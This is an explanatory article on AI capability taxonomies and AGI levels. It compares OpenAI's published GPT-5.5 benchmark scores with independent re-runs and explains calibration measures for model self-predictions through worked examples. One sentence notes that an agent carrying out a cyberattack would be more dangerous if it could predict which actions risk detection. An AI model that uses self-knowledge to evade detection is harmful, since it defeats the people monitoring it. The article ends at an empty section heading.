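# How AI capability is scored against taxonomies, and how reliable self-reported scores are

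## What is scored, who does the scoring, and what makes a score reliable

Researchers and AI companies often rate AI systems on scales of capability. Some scales rise in steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which a system matches people across most kinds of mental work. Others score abilities such as memory, reasoning and planning separately. Much of the evidence for a rating comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The company that built the system often runs the benchmarks itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also rate themselves by answering questions about their own abilities.

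OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and has since replaced it. The website Opper, which puts one question to dozens of models at a time, asked GPT-5.5 to rank itself from 0 to 5 on non-physical tasks from a wide range of domains. In Opper's *Can you rank yourself (and explain your choice) on this scale*, Level 2 means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 the 90th, Level 4 the 99th, and Level 5 better than every human. GPT-5.5 chose Level 3. Its stated reasons for not choosing Level 4 were that it makes mistakes, hallucinates (produces false statements as if they were fact) and can struggle with tasks that need deep specialist judgement.

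OpenAI had by then published a long table of its own benchmark results in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). An outside company, Artificial Analysis, then ran some of the same tests. Its *GPT-5.5* lists results for the model at "xhigh", the same reasoning-effort setting that OpenAI used. Four benchmarks appear in both: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), τ²-Bench Telecom (simulated customer service), MMMU-Pro (questions about images from many academic subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). OpenAI ran the last two both with and without tools, and its scores below are from the runs without tools.

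| Benchmark | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.6% | 93.5% | +0.1 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 98.0% | 93.9% | +4.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.2% | 80% | +1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4% | 45.8% | −4.4 |

A score's inflation is the amount by which the developer's published figure exceeds the result of an independent re-run. Here inflation is close to zero on the science questions, about one point on the image questions and about four on customer service. It is negative on the exam, where the independent score is higher. None of these gaps proves misreporting. A model takes a test through a harness (the software, prompts, tools and memory around it), and two testers rarely build the same one. In OpenAI's telecom runs, for instance, an older model, GPT-4.1, played the customer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, sometimes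 gets scores that differ from the published ones and attributes this to evaluation settings. It adds that testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting for how random the output is), so the exact cause is hard to find.

It takes several more steps to get from any of these percentages to a rating of "Level 3", which means outscoring 90% of skilled adults. A model that answers 93.6% of a set of science questions correctly has not necessarily done that.

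### Taxonomies, profiles and levels

A capability taxonomy is a list of abilities to judge a system on, with a rule for judging each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic eight. For each ability, evaluators give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a sample of people, whose measured performance is the human baseline. They then work out what share of those people the system beats.

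The result is ten separate scores. A set of scores like this, before they are added up, is a capability profile. Benchmarks provide the data for it, but a benchmark usually covers only one part of a taxonomy, and some parts have little coverage. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

A total score hides how a system's abilities vary across domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which also divides intelligence into ten domains, gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%, and describes their profiles across the domains as "jagged", with strong knowledge and very weak long-term memory storage. A system that scores 50% in all ten domains would have the same total as one that scores 100% in five and zero in the other five, but a company choosing between them for a particular job would want to see the domain scores.

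A level is an even coarser summary: a step on an ordered scale of capability, defined by what a system at that step can do. The percentile steps in Opper's question match those of Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind scale that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as requiring the given percentile "across most tasks". Converting a profile into a level requires a rule like this, and a system with uneven abilities can land on three different levels depending on whether the rule uses "most tasks", "every task" or "the average task". GPT-5.5's answer used different rules for different levels. It justified Level 3 by performance on "a wide range" of text-based tasks, but rejected Level 4 because the model is not reliably at the 99th percentile "across all domains". The model might not have qualified for Level 3 either under the stricter rule.

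### Developer self-reports and model self-reports

"Self-reported" can refer to claims made by a system's developer or by the system itself. A developer self-report is a score or capability claim published by the organisation that built the system, such as OpenAI's 93.6%. Epoch AI collects such scores from release papers, blog posts and documentation and compares them with its own standardised runs. A model self-report is the system's answer when asked what it can do or how likely it is to succeed, such as "Level 3".

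A developer's benchmark score normally comes from actually running the tasks and marking the answers. An outsider has to worry about the developer's choice of which benchmarks to publish, which harness to use and how much computing effort to spend, and about its commercial interest in a good result. An independent re-run reveals some of these problems, but outsiders cannot re-run tests that the developer keeps to itself. OpenAI's table has several of these, including Expert-SWE, an internal set of long coding tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. A re-run also does not reveal contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well for the outsider. The match on GPQA Diamond is therefore good evidence that OpenAI reported its result accurately, but much weaker evidence about how well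 GPT-5.5 reasons about science it has not seen before.

A model's self-report usually isn't based on any measurement. GPT-5.5 generated "Level 3" the way it generates any other text, without taking a test. Because the developer's training shapes what a model writes about itself, the answer is not really independent of the developer's opinion. It may still be informative, but showing that requires comparing what models predict they will do with what they then do.

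Such comparisons are easiest when the self-report concerns a particular task, as in "I have a 90% chance of solving this". Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model gives before attempting a task, from after-the-fact confidence in an answer it has already produced. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs the in-advance kind. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in words, or they can sometimes infer it from the internal probability the model assigns to each piece of text it generates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Only stated confidence is a self-report in the ordinary sense, and it is generally the only kind a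 user sees.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

"Calibrated" has two senses in writing about measurement. A capability scale is calibrated in the first sense when its levels have fixed meanings that two judges would apply in the same way, as a thermometer's marks are fixed to known temperatures. A forecaster is calibrated in the second sense when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. "Anchoring" is a clearer name for the first property, and it means tying a level to example tasks or to the share of people who succeed. "Calibration" can then refer only to the accuracy of stated probabilities.

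A level can be well anchored whatever its label. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* calls the level at the 99th percentile "Virtuoso", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls it "Exceptional", but the percentile is what anchors it. A percentile can do this only if the group of people and the tasks are stated. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. "Skilled adults" suggests a more demanding comparison. A system that drafts contracts better than 90% of people who finished secondary school may draft them worse than most lawyers. Opper's question left both the group and the tasks unclear, so its levels look better anchored than they are.

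Some scales deliberately have no anchors. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had models rate their own ability, effort and confidence from 1 to 10 without definitions, to elicit their default responses. A 7 for ability has no defined meaning on such a scale, but the ratings can still be useful if models tend to do better on tasks they rate 7 than on tasks they rate 4.

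Anchoring and calibration can fail separately. If a model predicts a 90% chance of success on each of a thousand named coding problems and solves 600, its predictions are clearly defined but overconfident. Another model might give well-calibrated probabilities for individual tasks but describe itself as "expert-level", which is too vague to check. Calibration is also a property of many predictions taken together, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so a single "Level 3" score can be correct or incorrect but not well or badly calibrated.

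### Measuring predictions: a worked example

Suppose a model predicts its chance of success on each of ten tasks before attempting them. It predicts 0.9 for six of the tasks and solves four of those. It predicts 0.6 for the other four and solves one.

The simplest check compares the mean prediction with the actual success rate. Here the mean prediction is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78, and the success rate is 5/10 = 0.50. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean prediction exceeds the success rate, which here is 0.28. Researchers have repeatedly found overconfidence in language models.

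Averages can hide errors that cancel. A model that predicts 0.9 on five tasks and solves three, then predicts 0.1 on five more and solves two, has a mean prediction of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.5. Its overconfidence is zero, though both of its numbers are badly off. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. It takes the gap between mean prediction and success rate in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size. For the original ten tasks, with one bin for each prediction:

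ECE = 0.6 × |0.67 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.60| = 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28

ECE equals overconfidence here only because the model's confidence was too high in both bins. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so a reported ECE means little unless the bins are reported too. For the model with the cancelling errors, ECE is 0.30 with two bins and zero with all ten tasks in one bin.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and its outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. Each of the four successes predicted at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and each of the two failures adds 0.81. At 0.6, the single success adds 0.16 and each of the three failures adds 0.36. The total is 2.90, which divided by ten predictions gives a Brier score of 0.29.

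None of these figures isolates discrimination, the model's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from the tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success had the higher prediction. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. If the success had 0.9 and the failure 0.6 in 12 pairs, the predictions tied in 11, and the failure had the higher prediction in 2, AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

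Now take a model that predicts 0.5 for every one of the same ten tasks and also solves five.

| Measure | Predicts 0.9 or 0.6 | Always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.28 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated here but useless for choosing between tasks. It also has the better Brier score, which may seem odd for a measure that is supposed to reward informative predictions. A standard decomposition, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues also use, explains why. With half the tasks solved, a constant prediction of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The overconfident model's score adds 0.08 to this for miscalibration and subtracts 0.04 for resolution, the extent to which its bins differ in success rate, for a total of 0.29. Its fault is easier to fix. Anyone who knew its record could read "0.9" as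 0.67 and "0.6" as 0.25, and the Brier score would fall to 0.21 with AUROC unchanged. Relabelling doesn't help with the constant model because it gives every task the same number.

Ten tasks are far too few to draw a conclusion from, though they are enough to show the arithmetic. Even if the probability of solving each task were exactly 0.6, a model would solve at most one of four tasks about 18% of the time.

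### Why reliability matters

Suppose each success in the worked example earns a dollar and each failure costs one, the payoffs Barkan and colleagues use in one of their experiments. Delegating a task then makes sense when its chance of success is above one half. A user who takes the model's predictions at face value delegates all ten tasks and breaks even. A user who corrects the predictions delegates only the six 0.9 tasks and comes out two dollars ahead. Accurate self-prediction matters more when a model works as an agent, taking actions with nobody reading its output first, because its confidence may then determine whether it acts, asks or stops. However, Barkan and colleagues note that an agent carrying out a cyberattack would be more dangerous if it could predict which actions would fail and risk detection.

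Rules for powerful systems similarly depend on scores. Burnell and colleagues argue that policymakers struggle to write effective rules without solid measurement. Companies already base safeguards on levels they assign themselves. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities as "High" under its own safety framework, with cybersecurity one step below "Critical", and adds safeguards accordingly. If a company assigns too low a level, it may never apply the safeguards that the correct level requires.

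Public claims about AGI are looser. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declares that AGI is here because OpenAI's Astra model meets a definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. In Opper's *Is AGI already achieved in AI?*, all 31 votes cast by models were "No". The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, since Forrester applied its own definition and Opper's question included none.

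## External taxonomies of AGI and how each one places a system

Researchers have published several frameworks for judging how close a system is to AGI. They differ over which abilities to measure, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out Levels of AGI in *Position* (2024), though the framework had circulated since 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. *A Definition of AGI* came out in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues' cognitive framework followed in March 2026. Levels of AGI and the cognitive framework both come from Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

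| Framework | What it scores | Rule | Human comparison | Who rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality | A percentile reached on most tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | Nobody specified; the authors give rough examples |
| OECD | Nine abilities, including robotics | Written descriptions of five levels | Varies from average to expert | A panel of experts |
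| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities | Up to 10 points each, added up | A well-educated adult | Anyone, by hand |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten abilities | Share of people outperformed, with no total | Adults with an upper secondary education | Testers, with an outside audit |

The same level number means different things in different frameworks. Level 2 in Levels of AGI means outperforming half of skilled adults, while Level 2 on an OECD scale is three levels below human ability.

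### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works, so it should not require consciousness or human-like thinking. It should also include what the system could do if people let it, so the ability to do a lawyer's work would count even if the law kept the system out of court.

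The scale has two dimensions: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. The higher levels are the percentile steps that also appear in Opper's question: Competent (50th percentile), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Each level can apply to a narrow field or to general ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman in a narrow field, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is rated Emerging in general ability.

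The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. The group therefore changes from task to task, and for a specialised skill it may be mostly professionals.

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which placed them at Level 1 (Emerging) overall.

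This rating dates from September 2023. The paper's September 2025 revision renames Level 4 but still lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and the first Gemini as its examples of general AI. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that "even in its 2025 update" the paper puts AI at "emerging AGI". The rating stayed the same only because nobody reassessed the systems. Todd describes the systems of 2026 as superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours and at science questions with known answers. Whether those abilities qualify as Competent AGI depends on which other tasks are included.

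The main objection to the framework is that it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues openly leave undecided which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory. They reply that choosing the tasks is too complex for one group and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They also think any such benchmark would have to keep growing, because nobody can write down everything a general intelligence could do. In the meantime, a critic can show that a system has not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't.

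That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the scale unable to settle close cases. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system reaches the 50th percentile on 60 of them. Under the "most tasks" rule, the system is Competent AGI. But elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. If the threshold were 90 tasks, the same system would still be rated Emerging. Much of the public disagreement about whether AGI has arrived could be about systems that fall between these two thresholds.

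An example from the paper shows how easily a rating made without measurement can depart from the level's definition. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But Expert is supposed to mean the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. DALL-E 2 might well have ranked much lower among working illustrators. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and note that DALL-E 2 might only be Competent in practice, since many users could not write prompts that produced its best results.

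At the top of the scale, the OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is too abstract to measure. The statistics support this objection. Even if a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, a 95% confidence interval still allows about 0.3% of the population to be better, which is 24 million of the world's eight billion people. In chess, testers can avoid this problem by comparing the system with the best players, but nobody knows which people are best at giving sensible advice.

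### Autonomy, and OpenAI's ladder

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which one to use. They may want a very capable system to act only as a tool, or want no AI when the goal is for a student to learn. The risks depend on this choice as well as on capability. Morris and colleagues list over-trust as a risk of using AI as a consultant, and misalignment (a system pursuing goals its users did not intend) and concentration of power as risks of using it as an agent.

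Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage ladder of AI progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last being AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The ladder assumes that systems gain these abilities in order, so a system that books travel reliably but reasons badly has no obvious place on it. OpenAI also gives no percentiles or task lists for the stages, and it decides for itself which one it has reached.

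### The OECD's nine scales

Two of the OECD scales are for robots, one rating how well they handle objects and the other how well they act on their own in the physical world. The remaining seven cover vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and knowledge (with learning and memory). Each scale has five levels, each with a written description. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers everything a human can do in that area. On the language scale, for instance, keyword search is at Level 1, while a Level 5 system would handle tone and humour and learn any language from a small amount of data.

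A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where they existed, and elsewhere relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. They rated AI as it stood in November 2024, giving it a 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and a 2 on the other five scales.

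Each of these nine ratings is the best that any kind of AI had reached, so together they do not describe a single system such as ChatGPT. Creativity is rated 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while the OECD calls language models typical Level 2 systems on the same scale. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at Level 2 for social interaction, but for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-4o remembers conversations well but has no body or fixed identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

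The amount of evidence behind the OECD's ratings varies widely. The vision rating drew on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of the sample were at Level 2, three reached Level 4 and none reached Level 5. The rating also drew on judgements about 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the language model ChatGPT 4o. For manipulation, a single author found 11 benchmark tasks, none of which fully covered the top two levels. For creativity, no comprehensive benchmark existed.

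The rule for awarding a level is not quite consistent either. In the overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level's description, but in the methodology chapter it describes a rated AI as able to simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level. For language, the experts gave language models a 3 even though the models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went along. Under the stricter wording, the rating would have been 2.

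The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. On the creativity scale, Level 4 matches the general population and Level 5 requires work on a par with that of world-class creators, such as an international bestseller. On the vision scale, Level 5 is ordinary human eyesight. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, although hardly any human would meet it.

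A more basic objection is that the scales were bound to place AI somewhere in the middle, because the experts put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones. Every rating was a 2 or 3. The OECD calls this clustering an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, and expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements. Its best defence is that human abilities change slowly, so Level 4 will mean the same thing in 2030 as it did in 2024. Later changes in the ratings would therefore be informative even if the design of the scales determined the starting point.

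That defence only works if somebody updates the ratings. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and a notice on Futurium, a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year. But *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper from February 2026 by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, still used the 2024 ratings. In May the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the scales to compare AI's abilities with the requirements of different occupations. In June the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured that measure but did not mention new ratings. The OECD does not seem to have published the update.

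At least one of the ratings has become harder to justify. In 2024 the experts kept problem solving at Level 2 because language models, including an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, were too brittle for Level 3. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Yet their scenario in which progress stalls puts problem solving at Level 2 in 2030, roughly unchanged from 2025. Level 3 also covers social and ethical reasoning, so an olympiad medal doesn't show that AI has reached it, but the original reason for the rating needs to be reassessed. If the ratings for AI are too low, any comparison with occupations will make jobs look further from automation than they are.

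### A score based on human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major individually administered intelligence tests. The theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one kind of memory test are usually good at several others, the method treats those tests as measuring a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with a few broad ones above many narrow ones.

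Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his 32 co-authors, who include one of the theory's developers, Kevin McGrew, adapted ten broad abilities for AI. Each is worth ten points out of 100, and a system with all 100 is an AGI by their definition. They gave equal weights in order to reward breadth. The published scores are these:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
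| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability splits into narrower ones that are scored separately. General knowledge, for example, gives two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The sample questions range from what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete to the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. GPT-5 got no points for memory storage, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and sticking to a user's corrections over time without a reminder.

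Hendrycks and his co-authors describe tasks instead of setting a fixed test, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best evaluations available at the time. They consider this more robust than an automatic benchmark, and it avoids having a single answer key that could leak into training data. But two assessors who pick different questions may give the same system different scores, and nobody can tell whether the system or the questions caused the difference.

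Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The second complaint is more serious. The standard is a "well-educated adult", meaning the abilities such people frequently have, not the combined expertise of all of them. But a well-educated historian who has forgotten her chemistry would still lose points. Without giving the whole set of tasks to real people, it is hard to know whether a typical well-educated adult would score 100 or 80. If the answer is 80, GPT-5 was 23 points below human level, not 43.

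Another objection is that a theory of human abilities may not apply to machines. Morris and colleagues had already warned that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers. In people, abilities are correlated, so a short test of one can reveal a lot about related ones. GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing new memories, a pattern that would suggest severe amnesia in a person. A good result on one test is therefore weaker evidence about other abilities in a machine than in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing narrow abilities one at a time rather than inferring them from a few general tasks. Their method doesn't require AI abilities to be correlated the way human ones are, but it still assumes that the human list of abilities is the right one.

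Even so, the profile is useful for seeing where a system falls short. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* assesses seven areas in which the GPT models lost many points, and whether fixing each one would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the one that produced modern language models. Those seven areas account for 42 of the 43 points that GPT-5 was missing, and the remaining point was lost on general knowledge.

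These scores are out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, and in August 2026 the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No scores for 2026 models seem to be public. The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests that a current system would score considerably higher, but the memory storage score stayed at zero, so extrapolating from the two totals would be a poor way to estimate a current system's score.

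### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The ten abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework overlap with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list, but the framework focuses on how to run the tests. Burnell and colleagues recommend tasks that target one ability at a time, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that no model has seen them in training. They also recommend that an independent third party audit the tasks and results.

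Comparing a system with the human baseline gives a percentile for each of the ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues don't combine these into one score, but describe some possible profiles. A system below the human median in any ability has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten can, as they put it, match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that.

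The claim about the median overstates the system's performance, because outperforming half of people at each ability doesn't mean outperforming half of people at all ten. If the abilities were independent, a system exactly at the median in each would beat only one person in 1,024 at all ten (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share is one in eleven. The claim about the 99th percentile is much more accurate. At most 1% of people can beat the system at each ability, so at most 10% can beat it at one or more of the ten.

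By the same arithmetic, and under the same assumptions, only about 9% of people would be above the median in all ten abilities, so most people would not meet the standard of "human-level in all ten abilities."

Testers also have to decide which tools a system may use. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any search engine or other software it normally comes with, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. They accept that this makes intelligence depend partly on the harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also stop a test from measuring the intended ability, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet shows nothing about its memory. Burnell and colleagues require at least that the people in the comparison get the same tools, which makes the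 comparison fair but doesn't show which ability produced the result.

Metacognition is one of the ten abilities. It includes knowing one's own limits and what one knows, noticing one's own errors, and accurately estimating how likely an action is to succeed or an answer to be right. The framework therefore treats the accuracy of model self-reports as something to measure alongside memory and reasoning. Comparing models with people on this ability means asking people to predict their own success on the same tasks, which they also do imperfectly. Morris and colleagues also wanted any AGI benchmark to include self-knowledge, and the OECD has a scale for metacognition and critical thinking. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score has no such category. Its closest measure gives points for retrieving facts without making them up, which a system could do by knowing a lot, even if it had very little idea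 of where its knowledge stops.

Burnell and colleagues concede that a list of human abilities may not suit machines. Some human abilities may be irrelevant to AI, and AI has some that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They also say that researchers have yet to show how weakness in a given ability affects practical work. They defend the taxonomy as a starting point and argue that a system's inability to do something most people can do is a failure of generality.

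The framework's greatest weakness so far is that it is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they also launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026 and the results were due on 1 June. Even a good set of winning tests would not be enough for a profile, because a representative sample of adults still has to take them. It is unclear whether anyone has yet put a real system through all the stages.

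### Choosing an average

GPT-5's total of 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten ability scores, so a point gained in mathematics makes up exactly for a point lost in memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors tested abilities separately to avoid general tasks that a system might solve by using one ability to compensate for weakness in another. But averaging the scores allows the same kind of compensation in the total.

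A geometric mean is much less forgiving. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the overall score zero. This is partly reasonable, because abilities often depend on each other, and an assistant that retains nothing from one day to the next may be useless on a month-long project however good its mathematics is. But the geometric mean also gives GPT-4 zero, so it shows no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were plainly very different. It can also change sharply with a small change in one ability. A single point for memory storage would have raised GPT-5 from 0% to 49%, while the arithmetic mean would have gone from 57% to 58%.

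*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise. It treats general intelligence as balanced competence, so that brilliance in one area should not fully pay for failure in another. To avoid picking one average, it uses a whole family of them, known as generalised means. For scores x₁ to x₁₀ and an exponent p, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. The lower the exponent, the less a high score can make up for a low one. The comparison below applies these means to the published scores and to an imaginary system that scores 5.7 in all ten abilities.

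| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 57% | 57% |
| 1/2 | 15% | 49% | 57% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 39% | 57% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% | 57% |

The coherence-based measure is the average height of the curve across the range of exponents. For GPT-5, the average from −1 to 1 is in the low twenties. The exact figure depends on whether the zero for memory storage is kept or replaced with a tiny positive number to avoid an undefined result. The even system still scores 57%. The measure therefore distinguishes GPT-5 from both GPT-4, which the geometric mean cannot do, and the even system, which the arithmetic mean cannot do.

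The measure's weak point is its range of exponents, which runs from −1 to 1. In the half below 0, a true zero in any area makes the whole average zero, so GPT-5, which had such a zero, could not have scored above 50% however well it did elsewhere. Starting the range at 0 would roughly double GPT-5's score. Choosing the range, like choosing the arithmetic mean, involves a judgment about how much weaknesses matter.

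*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also applies the method to 17 benchmark scores for four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. This extends the method to systems newer than GPT-5, but the results aren't comparable with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scores. Ordinary benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so a low score might mean a weak ability or just a hard test. The average penalizes low scores in either case, so adding one extremely difficult exam could make every model look less coherent even if none of them had changed.

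### Choosing the weights

Even with equal weights, a total score depends on how the taxonomy divides up abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll score has three memory abilities, which together carry 30% of the total. GPT-5 earned 8 of those 30 points. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one ability and put working memory under executive functions. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had combined their three memory abilities into one and weighted the resulting eight categories equally, GPT-5's total would have been 65% instead of 57%, with the same test results.

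The combined memory score is 2.7 out of 10, which raises the geometric mean of the eight scores from zero to 58%. The earlier zero therefore reflects both a real failure by GPT-5 and the decision to give that failure its own category. Any average that penalises imbalance is sensitive to how broad the categories are. A complete inability can go unnoticed in a broad enough category, while almost any system will score zero somewhere if the categories are narrow enough. The cognitive framework has no overall total, but the same problem arises within each category, since testers must still combine many tasks into a single score for memory or reasoning.

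Deliberate changes in weight matter less, at least when they are moderate. Giving memory storage 20% of the total and sharing the rest equally among the other nine abilities lowers GPT-5's score to 51%. Doing the same for mathematics raises it to 62%. Leaving out speed, which Burnell and colleagues measure separately because it depends partly on hardware, gives 60%. An employer could reasonably choose any of these weightings depending on the job, so there is good reason to publish all ten scores.

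A system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100% under every rule discussed here, whichever average and weights are used, and Hendrycks and his co-authors count only such a system as an AGI. People disagree about how to describe systems that fall short, and about how much credit a system should get for excellent mathematics if it can't remember what happened the day before.

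## How an anchored scale is built from rubrics and human data

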